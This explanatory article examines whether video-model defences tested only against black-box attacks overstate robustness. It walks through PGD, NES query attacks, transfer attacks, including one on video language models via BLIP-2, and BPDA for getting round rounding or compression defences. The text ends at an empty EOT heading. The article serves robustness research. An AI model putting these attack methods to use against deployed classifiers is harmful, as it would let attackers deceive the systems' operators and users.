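# Do defences tested only against black-box attacks give a false sense of security for video models?

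## What does it mean to test a video defence only against black-box attacks?

A video classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label to a short video clip. Most of the evidence on the security of these models comes from action recognition, where the label names what someone in the clip is doing, such as bowling or mowing a lawn. An attacker can make a model mislabel a clip by making small, specially computed changes to its pixel values, which are often invisible to a human viewer. In an example from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a model labels a clip "bowling" before the attack and "writing on board" after it, though the clip looks the same.

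Designers test a defence by attacking the defended model and counting how often it still gives the right label. Some rely mainly on black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the model's parameters (the numbers fixed during training) or its gradients (which show how the output responds to each input value). A good score shows how well the model withstood the attacks that the designers ran, and how much more it reveals about the model depends on a few definitions.

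### What a video classifier takes in and returns

A classifier receives a clip as a block of numbers. The clip has N frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, with C colour values per pixel. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defence, uses clips of 32 × 224 × 224 × 3, or about 4.8 million numbers. The classifier, written f, turns this block into one score per action class and predicts the class with the highest score. An outsider may not see all the scores. In the 2019 paper, which introduces the V-BAD attack, the attacker receives only the top label and its probability.

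Three families of model recur in the literature on attacks. One is C3D, from *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014). It extends the filters of an image network into time. Each filter covers 3 × 3 positions across 3 time steps, so it can respond to motion. The usual input is small, at 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels.

*Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017) introduces I3D, a video network made by inflating a trained image network. Each N × N filter becomes an N × N × N cube containing N copies of the original weights, each divided by N. If the input is a single photograph repeated as a video, the inflated network responds exactly as the image network does to the photograph. Training on video can therefore start from what the image network has already learned.

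SlowFast, introduced in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018), runs two pathways over the same stretch of video. In one typical version, the slow pathway takes 4 of 64 frames to capture objects and scenery, while the fast pathway takes 32 to capture movement and uses far fewer channels.

Videos are usually longer than one clip, so the software around the model has to pick frames and combine results. Feichtenhofer and colleagues averaged the scores from thirty views of each video, taking three crops from each of ten clips. Such choices affect robustness figures as well as accuracy, so two papers that attack "I3D" may be attacking rather different systems. Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *VCR-Bench* covers 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences, warn that reported robustness can reflect protocol and implementation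 as much as the model's behaviour.

The datasets are fewer than the models, and three of them carry most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Action classes | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 101 | 13,320 |
| HMDB-51 | 51 | 6,849 |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | about 240,000 for training, 20,000 for validation |

UCF-101 consists of user-uploaded videos with camera shake and cluttered backgrounds. They total 27 hours, according to Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) in *UCF101*. Each Kinetics-400 clip lasts about ten seconds and comes from a different YouTube video (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017, *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*).

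Robustness tests use only a small fraction of the available videos because attacking each one takes a lot of computation. The VideoPure experiments used one video from each of UCF-101's classes and 100 videos from Kinetics-400, and the main experiments in VCR-Bench also used 100. With about 100 videos, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, so a small difference between two defences is weak evidence that one is better.

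### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number, and that number is the perturbation budget, ε: the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255. With ε = 4/255, the attacker may raise or lower each colour value by at most four steps. The limit applies to every value separately, and the attacker is free to use it on all 4.8 million at once. If x is the original clip, x′ the altered one and y the correct label, then x′ is an adversarial example when

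max |x′ − x| ≤ ε and the predicted label for x′ is not y.

This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, is normally harder.

Perturbation budgets differ between papers, and scores obtained under different budgets are not comparable. The VideoPure experiments used 4/255 for most attacks, and Plinskiy and colleagues used 8/255 for attacks with access to gradients. V-BAD used 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is nearly 13/255 and more than three times the VideoPure figure.

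The budget also simplifies what attackers do. A real attacker may paste a logo over the frame or re-edit the video, which no limit on pixel changes describes well. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this kind of limit matches real threats poorly, but defend it as a minimum requirement. A model that cannot resist tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom, although a model that can resist them may still fail in practice.

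### Why a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Call the complete system F, meaning the classifier together with whatever defence surrounds it. Its robust accuracy at budget ε is

RA(ε) = average over clips (x, y) of [ min over all x′ with max |x′ − x| ≤ ε of 1{F(x′) = y} ].

The term 1{F(x′) = y} equals 1 when the system labels x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a clip counts only if the system labels it correctly under every change within the budget.

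Nobody can compute this minimum by trying everything. At ε = 4/255, most pixel values have nine permitted settings, which gives about 9 to the power of 4.8 million altered versions of one clip. An attack is a way of searching that space, and it ends with one candidate, A(x). Since A(x) is itself one of the allowed changes, the system's result on it can never fall below the minimum:

1{F(A(x)) = y} ≥ min over all allowed x′ of 1{F(x′) = y}.

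Averaging both sides over the test clips shows that the accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those clips. The two are equal only if the attack finds an adversarial example for every clip that has one. A weaker attack misses more of these examples, so the measured accuracy is higher. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, draw the same conclusion and add that such a bound "may give a false sense of security".

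The effect can be very large. In VCR-Bench, two variants of a single attack, which use different measures of visual similarity, left undefended classifiers with 65.0% and 3.8% robust accuracy. The variants work under different constraints, so the comparison is not exact. Still, anyone who saw only the first figure would think undefended models were considerably robust.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between its true error under attack and the error which that particular attack reveals. Their starkest example is an image defence, a neural network that removes adversarial noise from a picture before a classifier labels it. This defence had won a public competition against more than 100 black-box attackers. When Uesato and colleagues computed the attack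 on the classifier alone, the defended system kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at ε = 2/255. When they computed it on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%, so the system's obscurity to the first attack was 75 percentage points.

Using several attacks helps, provided the tester combines the results clip by clip. Suppose a system gets 100 clips right, then one attack breaks 30 of them and a second attack breaks 30 others. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but a clip that either attack can break is not robust, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting this way. Averaging the two scores would give 70% again, and including weaker attacks would raise the average.

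Some papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of originally correct clips that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is then clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered clips) multiplied by one minus that rate. TAdaFormer, the most robust model in VCR-Bench, has 79.96% clean accuracy and an average attack success rate of 49.5%, so its robust accuracy is 40.38%. UniFormerV2 has higher clean accuracy, at 86.73%, but its robust accuracy is only 26.98%. Because these robust accuracies are averages over attacks, they too are higher than a clip-by-clip worst case would be.

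### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for adversarial examples when gradients are available is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss function L, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. The procedure is short:

1. Start from the original clip, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
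3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original, then repeat from step 2 until the label is wrong or the allotted steps run out.

Written as one update, with Proj for the pulling back in step 4, this is

x′ ← Proj( x′ + α · sign ∇L( f(x′), y ) ).

The strength of a PGD attack depends on its settings. With a typical step size of a tenth of ε, ten steps are just enough to move a value from its starting point to the edge of the budget. The VideoPure experiments used ten steps, and VCR-Bench used 20 for its iterative attacks with gradient access. *FrameShield*, a 2025 paper on detecting unusual events in video, reports results with 1,000. More steps, several random starting points and a different loss function can all find adversarial examples that a quick run misses. Gowal and colleagues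 found the usual default settings suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over a year.

The search can fail even for very simple models. In a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two starting points succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs where an adversarial example existed. A variant that targeted each wrong class in turn succeeded on all of them. So full access to a model does not make the upper bound exact, though it usually brings the bound much closer to the true value.

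### What the attacker knows about the classifier, and about the defence

Step 2 of PGD requires the model's parameters. An attacker without them can use a transfer attack, computing the attack on a substitute model and hoping it also works on the target. In a query attack, the attacker instead submits altered clips to the target and uses its outputs to improve the next attempt. Both are black-box attacks, and the term seems clear enough as long as the target is a classifier with no defence.

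The term "black-box" becomes ambiguous once there is a defence. Many video defences work by purification, in which a function P cleans or reconstructs the clip before a separate classifier f labels it, so the defended system is F(x) = f(P(x)). A tester could call an attack "black-box" if the attacker knows everything about f but nothing about P, or if the attacker knows exactly how P works but has no access to the parameters of f.

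The difference shows in the formulas. An attacker who ignores the defence runs PGD on the classifier alone,

x′ ← Proj( x′ + α · sign ∇L( f(x′), y ) ),

and the tester then feeds the finished x′ to f(P(x′)). An attacker who takes the defence into account uses

x′ ← Proj( x′ + α · sign ∇L( f(P(x′)), y ) ).

The two versions differ only in the P inside the loss. In the first, nothing steers the search away from perturbations that P will remove, so the attack may well use its whole budget on them. In the second, a perturbation that P removes does not increase the loss, so the search moves on to others. The second version is harder to run if P has no usable gradient or behaves randomly, but attackers have standard workarounds, BPDA for the first problem and EOT for the second.

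Combining the two kinds of knowledge gives five cases. In the table, g stands for a substitute model of the attacker's own.

| Attack | Access to the classifier f | Knowledge of the defence P | What the attacker works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | None | None | Gradient of L(g(x), y) |
| Query | Outputs only | None | L(f(P(x)), y), estimated from the outputs |
| Defence-unaware | Full | None | Gradient of L(f(x), y) |
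| Adaptive black-box | None, or outputs only | How it works | L(g(P(x)), y) with a copy of the defence, or queries designed around P |
| Adaptive white-box | Full | Full | Gradient of L(f(P(x)), y) |

Against the defended system, a defence-unaware attack works like a transfer attack with the undefended classifier as the substitute, and Uesato and colleagues treat it as one. It is the easiest attack to misread because the attacker has every parameter of the classifier, which makes it sound like a worst case. The image denoiser's 75% score came from this kind of test.

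An attacker who queries the deployed product gets answers from f(P(x)), and so takes the defence into account even without knowing that it exists. But in the non-adaptive mode of VCR-Bench, a query attack queries only the original classifier, without the defence, which is added for the final measurement. Plinskiy and colleagues note that non-adaptive attacks can lead testers to overestimate robustness.

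The names in the literature do not follow this table. *VideoPure* (Jiang and colleagues) defines a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the model or the defence, and a gray-box attacker as one who knows everything about the model but nothing about the defence. It treats query attacks as a separate "soft" black-box setting, whereas in V-BAD the black-box attacker is the one who sends queries. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" for any partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters, and counts adaptive attacks as white-box. Uesato and colleagues describe two image defences whose designers both computed attacks on the undefended classifier, but one paper called the test "gray-box" and the other "white-box". Checking which function the attacker optimised is therefore safer than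 relying on the label.

### When a high score misleads

Some cases in the table are more informative than others. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, "but not the other way around". An attacker with full access can still run any black-box attack, so the strongest white-box attack is at least as strong as the strongest black-box one. *FrameShield* (2025) reports the expected result for a video system, where two query attacks reduced the detector's performance less than PGD with 1,000 steps did. Because the paper reports both kinds of attack, readers can see what the black-box results alone would have missed.

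When a defence is tested only against black-box attacks, a high score has two possible explanations, and we cannot tell from the score which is correct. There may be few adversarial examples within the budget, so the score is close to the true robust accuracy, or there may be many that the attack failed to find. Jiang and colleagues, who tested VideoPure against black-box and other attacks, say that black-box attacks often cannot fully assess a defence.

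Whether the score misleads also depends on what someone concludes from it. If a transfer attack at a given budget failed on 80 of 100 clips, no later attack can overturn that result. But concluding that the model is 80% robust at that budget is a claim about every possible perturbation, and a single better attack can refute it. That conclusion is safe only if the attack would have found any adversarial examples that existed, which still has to be shown for a video defence tested only against black-box attacks.

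## How do black-box attacks on video models work, and what does their failure show?

Black-box attackers cannot compute the gradient that PGD needs, so they must either estimate it from the target's outputs (a query attack) or use the gradient of a substitute model instead (a transfer attack). Both kinds of attack have fooled standard video classifiers, but their success rates vary widely, even against the same model. An attack may therefore fail because it is weak rather than because the model is robust.

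### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The obvious way to find a gradient from outside is to raise one pixel value slightly, submit the clip and see whether the loss goes up. For a 32-frame clip this takes about 4.8 million queries, and it yields the gradient for only one PGD step. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a cheaper method on images, called natural evolution strategies (NES). It changes all the values at once, in random directions:

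1. Draw a random noise pattern u of the same size as the input, with every entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Submit two altered inputs, x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small number, and work out the loss from the score that comes back for each.
3. Multiply u by the difference between the two losses, so that a pattern that raises the loss gets a positive weight and one that lowers it a negative weight.
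4. Do this for n patterns and average the results.
5. Take one PGD step with this average in place of the gradient, then start again from the new input.

Writing L(x) for the loss at the system's output on x, the estimate is

ĝ = (1 / 2σn) · Σ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, n.

For small σ, each difference divided by 2σ approximates the slope of the loss in the direction uᵢ. Each probe takes two queries.

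The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the target returns. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an image classifier at ε = 0.05. With the probabilities of all classes, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its probability, the median rose to 49,624. With no probabilities, they had to measure how well the target label survived random noise instead, and the median reached 2.7 million. At the price they quote for one commercial service, $2.40 per thousand predictions, that is about $6,500 per image, compared with $28 when the attacker sees every probability. A tester who hid the probabilities and allowed only 100,000 queries would have seen most attacks fail, even though the classifier and its adversarial examples were the same in all three cases.

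### Why a clip needs more probes than a picture

We can measure the quality of the estimate ĝ by the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient g. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine's approximate size follows from the formula above.

Suppose that g has length 1 and that the input has d values. Probe i contributes aᵢuᵢ to the average, where aᵢ is the slope along uᵢ. In the direction of g these contributions reinforce one another and average about 1. In each of the other d − 1 directions they are random, with mean 0, and after averaging they leave an error with variance 1/n. Together these errors have a length of about √(d/n). The cosine is therefore about 1/√(1 + d/n), and when there are far fewer probes than dimensions this simplifies to

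cosine ≈ √(n/d).

A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528, so 1,000 probes give a cosine of about 0.08. A 32-frame clip at the same resolution has d = 4,816,896, so 1,000 probes give only about 0.014. To reach 0.08 on the clip, the attacker needs 32,000 probes, or 64,000 queries, for every PGD step. At a cosine of 0.014, a small step in the estimated direction raises the loss by only about 1.4% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient.

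Measurements on video agree with the formula. Jiang and colleagues, who introduced the V-BAD attack in 2019, compared several gradient estimates with the true gradient on 50 clips from UCF-101. Plain NES on individual pixel values, with 48 probes, gave an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient was 0.0030. The formula gives 0.0032 for 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels. This version of the attack still succeeded on at least 96% of targeted attempts against I3D. Errors from different steps partly cancel, so an attacker with enough queries can succeed with a very poor gradient estimate.

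### Searching in fewer dimensions

Most work on video query attacks has gone into reducing the number of unknowns. V-BAD does this by starting with a guess at the gradient and correcting it. The attacker runs each frame through publicly available image classifiers and computes the change that would most disturb their features, the intermediate values from which a network derives its label. This gives a pattern of +1s and −1s covering the whole clip. The attacker cuts each frame of the pattern into an 8 × 8 grid, which makes 2,048 patches for 32 frames, and uses NES on the target to estimate one weight per patch. The weighted patches form the gradient estimate for one PGD step, and the attacker then makes a new guess.

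This reduces 4.8 million unknowns to 2,048, but the attacker gains only if the chosen directions contain more of the gradient than random ones would. If the attacker searches only m directions, n probes align with the best of them at about √(n/m), much better than the √(n/d) from searching all d. But m random directions contain only about √(m/d) of the gradient's length, and multiplying the two gives √(n/d) again.

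V-BAD's patches give a modestly better estimate of the gradient than unguided probes. With 24 probes, the estimate had a cosine of 0.0047, about twice the 0.0022 that the formula gives for unguided probes on frames of the size assumed above. Before correction, the image classifiers' pattern was useless as an estimate, with a cosine very slightly below zero, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the gap between image and video models. It was still a better starting point than a random pattern. In a trial on 20 action classes, successful attacks needed an average of 49,797 queries when they started from the image classifiers' pattern and 107,499 when they started from a random one.

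Another approach is to leave most of the clip unchanged. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, take the difference between the original clip and a clip from another class as the starting direction for the perturbation. They remove the perturbation from one frame at a time to learn which frames the wrong label depends on, and stop perturbing frames the attack doesn't need. They then use a saliency detector, which finds the parts of a picture that stand out, to limit the perturbation to regions such as the foreground. Finally, they use random probes to adjust the direction so that as small a change as possible along it flips the label.

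On C3D and UCF-101, these choices lowered the median number of queries from 17,998 to 12,940 for untargeted attacks and from 207,945 to 167,217 for targeted ones. However, they also increased the average change per pixel in targeted attacks by about a fifth. Choosing frames without choosing regions raised the targeted median to 313,229, because the search for frames used many of the queries. When Wei and colleagues confined untargeted attacks to a fifth of each frame on their 30 tuning videos, the success rate dropped from 100% to 90%. The model had not changed, so the extra failures came from the restriction.

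Li, Aich and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, exploit the time dimension instead. Their attack, GEO-TRAP, draws random noise for one frame, then shifts and zooms it to produce the noise for all the others. Each frame needs three parameters, two for the shift and one for the zoom. A 32-frame clip at 224 × 224 pixels therefore has 150,528 + 96 unknowns, roughly as many as a single image. Allowing rotation and skew as well, which takes six parameters per frame, raised the average number of queries against C3D on Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, from 1,602 to 2,716.

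The table gives the range of results over the models and datasets that each team tried.

| Attack | What the queries estimate | Budget | Untargeted: success, queries | Targeted: success, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD (2019) | 64 patch weights per frame | 13/255 | 100%, 197–3,642 | 93–100%, 34,260–84,294 |
| Heuristic attack (2019) | A direction within chosen frames and regions | None fixed | 100%, 8,422–13,312 | 100%, 144,918–399,655 |
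| GEO-TRAP (2021) | One noise frame and three parameters per frame | 10/255 | 76–100%, 521–17,716 | 40–100%, 6,198–141,629 |

The rows are not directly comparable. V-BAD's average query counts leave out failed attacks, GEO-TRAP's include them, and the heuristic attack's figures are medians. The heuristic attack also minimises the perturbation without capping it, so its 100% success rate was not measured under a fixed budget. All the targets were undefended classifiers, and the figures are five to seven years old, so they are best read as a record of what attackers could already do then.

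### Borrowing a gradient from another model

A transfer attacker can prepare a perturbation without contacting the target, but PGD fits it closely to the substitute model, including features that the target may not share. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, found one such feature in how models use time. On 400 clips from Kinetics-400, they measured how much each frame mattered to six video models, for instance by blanking it out and recording the rise in loss. The models' rankings of the frames correlated only weakly. A perturbation that disrupts the frames one model relies on may therefore miss the frames that matter to another.

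Their remedy is to compute the gradient on several time-shifted copies of the clip:

g = Σ wᵢ · T₋ᵢ[ ∇L( f(Tᵢ(x′)), y ) ], summed over i = −K, …, K.

Here f is the substitute model, Tᵢ shifts the clip by i frames, K is the largest shift, and T₋ᵢ moves the resulting gradient back into the original order. The weights wᵢ can be larger for small shifts. Averaging makes the gradient depend less on the exact frames that the substitute relies on. The attack's average success rate was 61.56% on Kinetics-400 and 48.60% on UCF-101.

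The substitute can be an image network instead of a video model. *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (2021) describes an attack that alters each frame so that an image network's features for it point as far as possible away from those of the original frame. The attacker then reassembles the frames and tries the clip on a video model. The average success rate was 77.88% on Kinetics-400 and 65.68% on UCF-101. The attack is based on the observation that image and video networks have similar low-level features, which respond to simple local patterns in a picture.

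On UCF-101, temporal translation failed about half the time and the image-based attack about a third of the time against ordinary, undefended video classifiers. A defended model that withstands half of such attacks might do just as well without its defence. To tell whether the defence helped, a tester needs the undefended model's score under the same attack.

Researchers have since applied image-based attacks to video language models, which answer written questions about a video. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used BLIP-2, a model that handles images and text, as the substitute. They ran 50 steps of PGD on 30% of the frames, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The loss targeted both BLIP-2's visual features and the component that passes those features to its language model. They then copied each frame's perturbation to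 the frames that follow it, because a video language model reads only a sample of frames and the attacker does not know which ones.

Across four target models, the attack changed an average of 57.98% of previously correct answers to wrong ones on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos. For a second set, MSRVTT-QA, the paper's abstract gives 58.26%, but its results for the individual models average 60.76%. These figures are for question answering, and another language model judged whether each answer was right, so they are not directly comparable with the success rates for action recognition.

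*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) drops the repeated optimisation steps as well as the queries. The attack takes an unrelated video and finds the frame with the most motion. It runs the video through a public classifier and uses guided backpropagation to compute which pixels in that frame contributed most to the label. It then scales the resulting map, clips it to the perturbation budget and adds the same map to every frame of the video being disguised.

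FeatureFool fooled C3D and I3D on 70% to 74% of clips, and most of the altered clips still fooled the models when Tang and colleagues added either of two video defences. In these main results, the map came from a model with the same architecture and training data as the target, which a black-box attacker usually can't count on having. When the map came from the other architecture, the success rate was 64% to 68%.

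The perturbation is also fairly large. Judging by the paper's image-quality figures, it typically changes each pixel value by about 9 out of 255, more than twice what a 4/255 budget allows. On C3D and UCF-101, the success rate rose from 27% at the weakest scaling to 96% at the strongest, which damaged the picture considerably.

### What a failed attack can mean

A black-box attack may fail because the model is robust on the clip tested, or because the attacker ran out of queries, chose a poor substitute model, or faced a defence that disturbs the gradient estimate.

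How often an attack fails within a query limit depends on how well it searches. The V-BAD experiments tested a classifier that processes frames with an image network and combines them with a recurrent network. In targeted attacks on this classifier using UCF-101, with the same budget and the same limit of 300,000 queries, plain pixel-by-pixel NES failed on 39.6% of clips and V-BAD failed on 6.9%.

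Within 200,000 queries, GEO-TRAP's targeted attacks on UCF-101 succeeded on 95.0% of clips against SlowFast but only 40.0% against TPN, a network that analyses actions at several speeds. Li and colleagues conclude from their untargeted results that TPN is more robust to black-box attacks. They may be right, and the two rival attacks they tried also did badly against it. The targeted attacks on TPN used 141,629 queries on average, including failures. If every failed attack used its full allowance, the successful ones needed only about 54,000 each, so the failures ran for much longer than the average success. Perhaps no adversarial example existed for those clips, or the search was stuck in an unhelpful direction. Black-box results cannot show which. An attack with access to TPN's gradients could at least rule out robustness, by finding the examples that GEO-TRAP missed.

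The success of a transfer attack can depend on the choice of substitute model. Huang and colleagues attacked VideoChat, a video language model, on MSVD-QA. Two attacks computed on other video language models succeeded between 5% and 15% of the time. Their own attack, computed on BLIP-2, succeeded 63% of the time, close to the 69% they obtained with full access to VideoChat. The substitute does not explain the whole gap, because the attack methods also differed. Some of the low success rates may not reflect real damage. Under one attack with a 13% success rate, VideoChat's overall accuracy was slightly higher than on clean videos, because other answers had changed from wrong to right. A tester who used only other video language models as substitutes, the obvious choice, would have judged VideoChat nearly immune.

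A defence can also interfere with the measurement on which a query attack depends. Suppose that it adds randomness, so that submitting the same clip twice gives losses that differ by chance, with standard deviation s. Each probe then measures the slope plus some noise. If G is the length of the true gradient, the derivation above gives

cosine ≈ √(n/d) / √(1 + s² / (2σ²G²)).

If the noise is ten times as large as the typical slope, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many probes for the same alignment. An attack that took 5,000 queries would then take around half a million and fail in a test limited to 100,000, even though the randomness may not have affected the adversarial examples themselves.

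Rounding can have the same effect without any randomness. V-BAD's probes change individual pixel values by much less than one step on the 0–255 scale. If the system rounds its input to whole pixel values, both clips in a pair will nearly always become identical and receive the same score, which makes the estimated gradient zero. An attacker who knows about the rounding can choose a larger σ, so that the clips still differ after rounding and their scores differ again.

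## How can a defence stop black-box attacks and leave the model open?

An attacker with full access to a rounded or randomised system faces the same difficulty as a query attacker, because the exact gradient is often useless too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examines this problem in image classifiers, and its account applies equally to video defences. Defences can also score well for reasons unrelated to gradients. They may remove the traces of particular attacks, or the tester may have made the adversarial clips before adding the defence.

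### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say that a defence has obfuscated gradients when its design makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding is the simplest cause, but a clustering step, such as the one in the video defence SecVid, can also cause them.

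Stochastic gradients depend on new random choices that the defence makes for every input, so a gradient from one run may point the wrong way on the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long computations. To find the gradient through 50 successive steps, a computer multiplies 50 factors. If each factor is 0.8, the product is about 0.00001, and if each is 1.2, the product is about 9,100. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small value alone does not weaken the attack, but at such extremes numerical errors can determine the sign.

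VideoPure has a long chain of this kind. It purifies a clip with a diffusion model, a generative network that removes noise in many small steps. Its designers, Jiang and colleagues, write that diffusion purifiers work by making the attacker's gradients explode or vanish, or by exhausting the attacker's computer memory. They deliberately complicated the chain by classifying the intermediate result of every step and taking a vote. This makes attacks harder to compute, but does not necessarily make adversarial examples rarer.

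### The 2018 study

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attackers. The researchers excluded two other defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. They checked each of the nine for signs of obfuscated gradients and, where they found them, tried to get around them within the perturbation limits set in the original paper.

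Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under the study's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of yes/no threshold tests | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, rounds, compresses or rebuilds the picture | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbouring inputs | 5% |
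| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Adjusts the picture to make it more probable under a generative model | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with the closest one a generator can produce | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the classifier on adversarial examples | 47% |
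| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made for an earlier model | 15% |

The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. Where a paper combined its idea with adversarial training, the figure is for the idea alone. The last two defences showed no obfuscation, and the study's attacks could not reduce their accuracy below what their designers claimed.

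The study examined image defences from eight years ago and their claims of white-box robustness. It still matters for black-box tests because a query attack estimates the same gradient that a white-box attack computes, so both can fail if that gradient is useless.

### Rounding, one pixel at a time

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A pixel at 122 becomes 128. A query attacker who probes it with changes of ±1 submits 121 and 123, which also become 128. The classifier receives the same value both times, so the estimated gradient is zero. The exact gradient is also zero, so white-box PGD leaves the pixel unchanged.

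A change of −3, however, gives 119, which becomes 112. With a budget of 4, the attacker has moved the classifier's input by 16.

The values from 120 to 135 all round to 128. With a budget of 4, an attacker can make the lowest four round to 112 and the highest four round to 144, but the eight in between still round to 128. If pixel values are evenly spread, rounding protects half of them completely and exposes the other half to a change four times the budget. Whether that makes the classifier safer depends on how it responds to fewer, larger changes, and a failed search with tiny probes is not evidence either way.

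Rounding therefore blocks query attacks that use small probes. Wider probes get through, since a probe of ±8 crosses a rounding edge from any starting value. Attacks that use only the label can also get through. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced one, the Boundary Attack. It starts from a picture that the model already mislabels, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original in random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. It never estimates a gradient, so a zero gradient does not stop it.

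Preprocessing can still slow such attacks down. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found that adding one preprocessing step in front of an image classifier made leading query attacks up to seven times less effective. They explain that after preprocessing, some changes to the input no longer affect the output, such as changes to parts of the picture that the software crops out. In their slides, they add that an attacker who knows about the step can do much better.

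Transfer attacks need no gradient from the target, but rounding still erases many of their changes. If an attack moves every pixel by 4 without regard to the rounding, about three quarters of the changes disappear and the rest grow to 16. Even so, Carlini and colleagues consider transfer attacks particularly good at beating defences that work by making gradients useless. For example, a transfer attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack had left it at 80%.

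### BPDA: putting back a missing gradient

An attacker who knows about the rounding can approximate the missing gradient using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in the 2018 study. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces it with a similar, smooth function when working backwards to compute the gradient.

Many purifiers return something close to their input, so that P(x) ≈ x. The simplest smooth stand-in is then the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. This gives

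∇ₓ L( f(P(x)), y ) ≈ ∇_z L( f(z), y ), evaluated at z = P(x).

In other words, the attacker purifies the clip, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified clip, and uses it to update the unpurified one.

If lowering the pixel at 122 would increase the loss, PGD with BPDA and a step size of 1 moves it to 121, then 120, then 119. The first two steps don't change the classifier's input, but the third takes the pixel past the rounding edge, so the rounded value drops from 128 to 112.

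The attacker must keep the real defence in the forward pass. Using the identity in both passes removes P from the formula, so the attack no longer accounts for the defence. In the 2018 study, using the stand-in for both passes was useless against one defence and many times less effective against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong.

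The same method works for compression. JPEG represents a picture as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each one, so its gradient has the same problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the identity to bypass both rounding and JPEG on images. Jiang and colleagues used the same approximation for whole video clips, reasoning that a purified clip keeps most of the original's structure.

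When a defence's output has a different form from its input, the attacker needs another stand-in. For thermometer encoding, the 2018 study replaced each yes/no test with a gradual ramp. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0% for the encoding alone. With adversarial training added, it fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. So a BPDA attack may fail only because the attacker chose a poor stand-in.

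### EOT: averaging over random choices

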